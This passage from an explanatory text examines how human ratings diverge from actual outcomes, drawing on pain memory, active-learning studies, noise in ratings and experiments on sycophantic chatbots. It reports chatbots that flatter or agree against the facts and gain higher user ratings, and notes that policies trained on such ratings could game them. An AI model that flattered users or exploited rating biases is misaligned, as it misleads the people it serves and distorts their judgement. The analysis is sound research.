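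These findings are a problem for the two-reward model, which treats a rating as a discounted sum of contributions from each step. Two invented sessions show why.

| Pain in each minute | Total | Average | Average of worst and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8, 6 | 18 | 6 | 7 |
| 4, 8, 6, 2 | 20 | 5 | 5 |

The second session is the first plus another minute of milder pain. It involves more pain in total, but a patient who judges it by the average, or by the worst and last minutes, will remember it as better.

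Changing the rewards or the discount factor doesn't solve this, as long as each minute's reward depends only on the pain in that minute. Suppose the pain stays at a constant level p for n minutes. The discounted sum is

r(p) · (1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹)

Suppose a patient's rating of a session is the sum of a reward r(p) over n time steps at a constant pain level p. If the patient ignores duration, the rating is the same whether n is 10 or 20, which is possible only if r(p) is zero. But if r(p) is zero at every pain level, a session of constant agony gets the same rating as a painless one.

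As with the student who rates a course by its worst moment, a sum of rewards can represent these ratings if the state records enough of the past, which here may include the average pain so far and the number of minutes. But a policy trained on these ratings could raise them by adding a few mild minutes to the end of a session or a few easy exercises to the end of a course.

### Feeling that one has learned

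Students can misjudge a class even right after it ends. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching physics to 149 Harvard students. In the active class, students tried to solve problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solution. In the passive class, they listened to a polished lecture with the same handouts, problems and solutions. Each student took one class of each kind, on different topics. One group took the active class first, and the other took the passive class first.

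After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a 12-question test. Compared with lectures, active classes raised test scores by 0.46 standard deviations but lowered the feeling of learning by 0.56. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in an active class would score higher than about 68% of students in a lecture. If we treat the teaching methods as two policies, ranking them by students' reports gives the opposite order from ranking them by test scores.

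The likely reason is that a smooth explanation is easy to follow, which feels like learning. Students felt they had learned more when they rated the instructor as effective, by which they mostly meant clear and well organised. Once the analysis included that rating, the teaching method no longer predicted how much they felt they had learned. Of 17 students interviewed later, 15 found the active classes disjointed. A tutoring program rewarded for how much students feel they have learned might therefore show full solutions too often, since reading a solution is much like listening to a lecture.

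Two further studies give conflicting evidence about how general the effect is. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses with little. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, students felt they learned more from active sessions. These medical students already had degrees, which may have made them better judges of their own learning. Deslauriers and colleagues found that the feeling of learning matched test scores more closely among students who already knew more physics, which gives this explanation some support.

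Students can also change their minds. At the start of another course, an instructor spent 20 minutes explaining why active learning works and why it can feel unproductive. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their view of its effectiveness had improved. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that overall evaluations rose in every Harvard course his team had converted to active learning. So the misleading reports may come mainly from students who are new to the method, though it is unclear how much of the later approval came from experience and how much from the instructor's persuasion.

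### Rating a chatbot that agrees

Chatbots often flatter people or agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people to see how users rate such answers and how the answers affect them. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the other two, people imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them in the wrong, and then read one reply.

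Across the experiments, people rated the endorsing answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. After the live conversations, those who had talked to the endorsing chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Nobody knew the other side of these real conflicts, so some of the endorsed users may well have been right. The effects on people's judgement were larger in the imagined disputes, where most outsiders disagreed with the user.

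Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism, so people may have been marking down the criticism as much as rewarding the praise. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral chatbot that offered several points of view without taking sides. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal problems with an assigned chatbot every other day or used no chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than users of the neutral one did. But they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70.

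That difference is small, the researchers had labelled the measure as exploratory, and people didn't spend less time with others. Still, both findings come from people's own reports. A designer would choose the sycophantic chatbot if they asked users "was this conversation helpful?" but the neutral one if they asked about users' social lives.

More flattery doesn't always earn higher ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one language model four sets of instructions and measured how often its answers were still correct after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Separately, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

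| Instructions | Correct after pressure | Satisfaction compared with the accuracy-first version |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% | 0 |
| None | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Be supportive, disagree gently | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Agree, even against the facts | 8.7% | +0.52 |

People were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with any other, but the differences among the other three were not significant. The model without instructions already agreed with users often, which may be why more agreement did not significantly raise satisfaction. Satisfaction therefore barely distinguished a model that kept 60% of its answers correct from one that kept 9%.

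These people were discussing opinions and did not see the factual test, so they didn't knowingly prefer wrong answers. They may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone rather than its independence, since the instructions changed both. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from the four versions, and the quality of the final emails, as judged by another language model, did not differ significantly between versions.

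### How noise lowers a correlation

People also give different ratings to the same thing on different days. Write a rating as y = v + e, where v is the average rating the person would give over many repetitions and e is random noise. If the noise is unrelated to the proxy reward x, it doesn't change the covariance between x and the rating, but it increases the spread of the ratings. The Pearson correlation divides by that spread, so

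r(x, y) = r(x, v) · √R

Here R is the reliability, the share of the ratings' variance that isn't noise. If half the variance is noise, even a proxy that follows v perfectly has a correlation with the ratings of only √0.5, or about 0.71.

The same formula can correct a measured correlation. The last column below applies it to the correlation of 0.183 between points and test gains in the final year of the tutoring study.

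| Reliability of the outcome | Highest possible correlation | What 0.183 would be without the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

The gain is plausibly unreliable because it is the difference between two test scores and combines the noise of both. If each test has reliability R and their scores have a correlation of c, the reliability of the gain is (R − c)/(1 − c). Two good tests with R = 0.8 and c = 0.6 give a gain with a reliability of only 0.5. Noise may therefore have hidden part of the relation between points and learning, but the correlation is still weak after correcting for a reliability of 0.5.

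Designers can estimate R by asking people to rate the same thing twice. If the noise in the two ratings is independent, the correlation between them is R. Averaging k such ratings raises the reliability to

kR / [1 + (k − 1)R]

If a single rating has a reliability of R = 0.5, the average of ten ratings has a reliability of 0.91, and the highest possible correlation rises from 0.71 to 0.95. The brain-stimulation study averaged each policy's results over more than ten sessions, so random noise is probably a smaller problem there than in the tutoring study.

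Averaging doesn't fix the other faults. If a thousand customers rate a chatbot before discovering that it misled them, their average rating will be precise but misleading. Noise also weakens a correlation but doesn't reverse it, so it can't explain why physics students consistently felt they had learned less in the classes that taught them more.

### Whose judgement should count?

When a person's report disagrees with another measure, one position is that the report is the final authority. For pain or boredom this is hard to dispute, because nobody else has access to the experience, and observers who try to judge it make mistakes. *Clinician-reported Gloucester Comfort Scale scores underestimate patient discomfort and pain during colonoscopy* bases the finding in its title on a comparison of clinicians' scores with patients' reports at two Amsterdam centres. Treating the report as final also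 stops designers from overruling people for their own good.

But people can give conflicting reports about the same thing. If a customer rates a chatbot 5 on Monday and 2 on Thursday, after the television arrives, deferring to her doesn't determine which rating to use. The same problem arises when patients' minute-by-minute pain scores differ from their later ratings. Scientific American's *Colonoscopies Clarify Inner Workings of Minds* quotes Kahneman as saying, "Confusing experience with the memory of it is a compelling cognitive illusion," which suggests trusting the reports made during the procedure. However, the memory also has consequences. Of the patients who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences, 45% had another within about five years, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad. For someone at risk of cancer, a milder memory could be worth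 a few extra minutes of discomfort. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* examines the ethics of extending a procedure for this purpose.

Others would rather rely on measured outcomes, such as test scores or tremor. A charming lecturer can make students feel they have learned when they haven't, and a test can reveal this. Deslauriers and colleagues therefore advise caution with student evaluations of teaching. But someone other than the student or patient chose what to measure, so measurements can be as incomplete as the rewards they are supposed to check. A physics test doesn't show whether the class put a student off physics, and a tremor score doesn't reflect that a patient may prefer a little more tremor to slurred speech.

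A third group gives priority to what people would say later, or with better information. This explains why most of us would trust the customer's Thursday rating over her Monday one. She knows more on Thursday and would probably agree that her first rating was a mistake. This approach also lets people correct their own reports, so designers don't have to.

Nobody observes a fully informed judgement, though. Designers must decide how long to wait and which facts to provide, and both choices can affect the answer. The policy can also change the person who will later judge it. Someone who has talked to a flattering chatbot for months may sincerely approve of the outlook it encouraged. Hindsight feedback is therefore most convincing when the new information is a plain fact, such as a television's resolution, and the person's goal has stayed the same.

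These positions conflict less if each applies to a different question. We can learn whether a session hurt from the patient's reports during it, and whether a student can solve a physics problem from a test. The person herself should judge whether the pain or effort was worth it, once she knows the results. The positions still conflict when designers need one number to rank policies.

The human return in the brain-stimulation study combines the measures into one score, with a weight of 50% on the patient's rating and 25% each on hand speed and tremor. These weights match each measure's influence on the score only if the measures vary by similar amounts between policies. Suppose all three run from 0 to 100, but ratings differ between policies by at most 10 points and tremor scores by up to 60. The rating can then change the score by up to 5 points and tremor by up to 15, so tremor can have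 three times the effect despite having half the weight.

Fixed weights also mean a constant trade-off between the scores. On those scales, a policy that raises the rating by 20 points while lowering the hand-speed and tremor scores by 15 each still gains 2.5 points. That gain may be right if the patient is happier because her speech is clearer, but not if she is happier only because the session ended pleasantly. The total is the same in both cases, and the weights are the same for a violinist as for someone who mainly wants to talk to her grandchildren. If patients already consider tremor in their ratings, the total counts it twice.
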